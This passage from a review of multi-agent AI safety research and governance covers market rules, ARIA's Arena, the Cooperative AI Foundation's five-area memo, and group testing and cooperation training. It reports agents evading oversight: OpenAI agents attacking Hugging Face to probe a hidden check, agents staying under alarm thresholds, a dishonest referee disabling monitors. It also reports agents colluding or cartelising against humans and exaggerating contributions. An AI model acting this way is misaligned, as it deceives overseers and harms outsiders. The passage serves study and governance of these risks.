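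Within the market, agents would pay for costs they impose on others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a shared database if 95% of that text repeated existing entries. A charge could also have helped with Anthropic's flooded job queue. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents would have paid €2,400 for their 2.4 million requests, or about €20 per accepted job.

Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent ask a higher price. Suppose the checks add €2 to the price of a job and a failure would cost the buyer €500. A certified agent is worth the extra €2 if certification lowers the risk of failure by at least 0.4 percentage points. But if a failure would harm only other people, a self-interested buyer has no reason to pay extra. Certificates therefore can't replace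 charges or legal liability.

Agents might learn to stay just below any limit that triggers an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the limits secret and changing them. But secrecy can backfire. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a check they believed was hidden from them.

The layers provide strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. In this design, AI judges would decide whether an agent had fulfilled a contract, and an AI overseer would decide whether a dishonest agent lost its deposit. If both ran on the same model as the agents they judged, one flaw could defeat several layers at once. Whoever controlled the central registry and monitors could also disable them or turn them against others, as the dishonest referee did in the simulated town.

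The paper suggests that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions more easily than a model's hidden reasoning. The OpenAI incident is a counterexample, because staff let the test continue even after they had found an earlier message board.

### Contracts between agents that don't trust each other

The third paper behind the call, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), explores how agents could use cryptography and secure hardware to make binding agreements without a platform in the middle. For example, a borrower's agent could show a lender a financial history and later get proof that the lender had deleted it. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for the pollution the van causes in their street, a deal too small for people to negotiate themselves.

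ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million, several times the budget of the joint call. ARIA plans to open an Arena, a physical site in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. It is building the site with three firms, including Andon Labs, which found Claude forming cartels in its vending-machine tests. The opening has been delayed from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027.

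In the Arena's challenges, each agent's main scores will be for completing its task and for respecting its security policy, for instance by not leaking data. Neither score covers harm to outsiders, so sellers that secretly fixed prices could do well on both. ARIA lists the risk that agents with cryptographic skills will "collude and cartelise against humans". If the Arena showed that agents form more cartels once they can make binding promises, ARIA would have good reason to fund ways of detecting cartels before it distributes the tools.

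### Five areas for governments and companies

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) turns from research to governance. It summarises a memo of September 2026 that draws on a workshop the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo recommends action in five areas:

- Identify: create standard IDs for agents and registries of models, so that investigators can find out who is responsible for an action.
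- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they fight, collude or give in to manipulation.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- Report: set up channels for reporting incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

Supporters of IDs often compare them to the transponders that broadcast a ship's identity, position and course. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* makes this comparison and points out that most AI agents are currently almost invisible. But an operator could run an agent without an ID, just as a captain can switch off a transponder. IDs would help most if marketplaces and other platforms refused to deal with agents that had none.

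Forty experts attended the workshop, but who should do this work is still an open question, and the foundation made it the subject of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*. The best order for the measures depends on what goes wrong in practice. If investigators usually can't tell whose agent caused an incident, IDs should come first. In the OpenAI case, the owner was known, and the bigger problems were that nobody acted on an early warning and outsiders bore much of the harm. If most incidents are like that, reporting and liability should come first.

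### Few group tests in system cards

Developers describe a new model's tests and risks in a system card. When Anderson reviewed the state of testing on 26 August 2026, he found only two examples of group tests in these cards. They were Vending-Bench Arena and a set of basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 that measured what groups could do, not how they tended to behave. The count may have risen since, because his review predates the cards for models released that autumn.

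Developers could begin with tests that already exist. Vaid's faulty programming problem needs only one agent and a prepared record, and Anthropic's hiring exercise needs four agents. Both revealed large differences between models. If these small tests predicted problems in larger groups, developers would have little reason to leave them out of system cards.

Anderson also wants developers to prepare for groups with more ambitious goals than their members usually have. He reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. He concedes that the OpenAI incident is mixed evidence, because those agents sought help when they got stuck, but their goals never went much beyond passing their test. Records of several such groups over time would show whether their goals tend to grow.

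### Does individual alignment come first?

Tomašev and colleagues would admit only individually aligned agents to their market, although they regard the market's rules as the first layer of defence. ARIA thinks researchers can study coordination separately and make progress even with "misaligned" agents. The joint call leaves out single-agent safety, partly because other programmes fund it, including a Schmidt Sciences programme on misalignment in frontier systems. They differ on whether research on groups can go ahead without individual alignment, but none of them argues that individual alignment is unimportant.

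ARIA's view is convincing where software can enforce the rule, since encryption protects data whatever an agent's goals are. It is less convincing for price-fixing, in which agents misuse a legitimate ability to make deals. Experimental results are also mixed, since a newer Claude model nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and organisations in some settings but not all. Developers could reasonably concentrate on individual alignment if scores from individual tests predicted how models behave in unfamiliar groups, but work on groups would be urgent if models with similar scores formed very different groups, as they did in the donation game.

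### One operator's agents or many principals?

Schmidt Sciences' call excludes solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent, because no such overseer exists when agents belong to different principals. It also favours problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, and a company has an interest in making its own agents work well together. Policy researchers make a similar distinction. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) covers agents under a single governance separately, and Nugteren writes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that different set-ups raise different governance problems.

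However, the most serious incident so far involved one operator's agents. Apart Research cites a claim by the campaign group ControlAI that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations affected by its agents. The company's interest in its own products did not prevent harm to those outsiders. Much of the experimental evidence comes from copies of one model, and nobody knows how much of it applies to agents from rival developers. Repeating the main experiments with groups of agents from different developers would show this. If the same failures appeared, studying one operator's agents would be an inexpensive way to learn about both situations. If the mixed groups failed in different ways, the call's narrower focus would be justified.

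### Could training for cooperation produce collusion?

OpenAI believes that training its model to work as a subagent made it defer to other agents. Anderson expects developers to train agents in groups more often, and warns that each kind of group training has its own side effects. Competitive training could make agents exploitative. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents could learn to exaggerate their contributions or hide their methods from teammates. Using an AI grader to penalise such behaviour might only train them to hide it better.

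The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) had already recommended training for more cooperative behaviour and less collusion, along with measures in the wider ecosystem. The joint call is more cautious and excludes funding for cooperation training that researchers test only on single agents or pairs. Hammond urged researchers to consider whether their work could backfire, according to the foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026).

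At the same event, Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research suggested a different approach, which is to look for changes that improve the outcome without anyone having to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. Suppose two agents want the same server and will either make a deal or fight by flooding it with requests. Their principals could agree to replace any fight with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the fight would. If the agents would have fought, both sides avoid the losses from fighting, and if they would have made a deal, nothing changes. This works only if the lottery doesn't alter how the agents bargain, and it protects the two principals but not necessarily anyone else.

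A developer could train several versions of one model with different amounts of teamwork to find out whether models that cooperate more also collude more. Researchers would then measure how well each version shares legitimate work and how readily it fixes prices. If both rose together, outside rules and monitoring would deserve more funding than training. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes a student who is studying the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly. If ordinary teamwork uses the same circuits, it will be hard to train away covert coordination without weakening teamwork.
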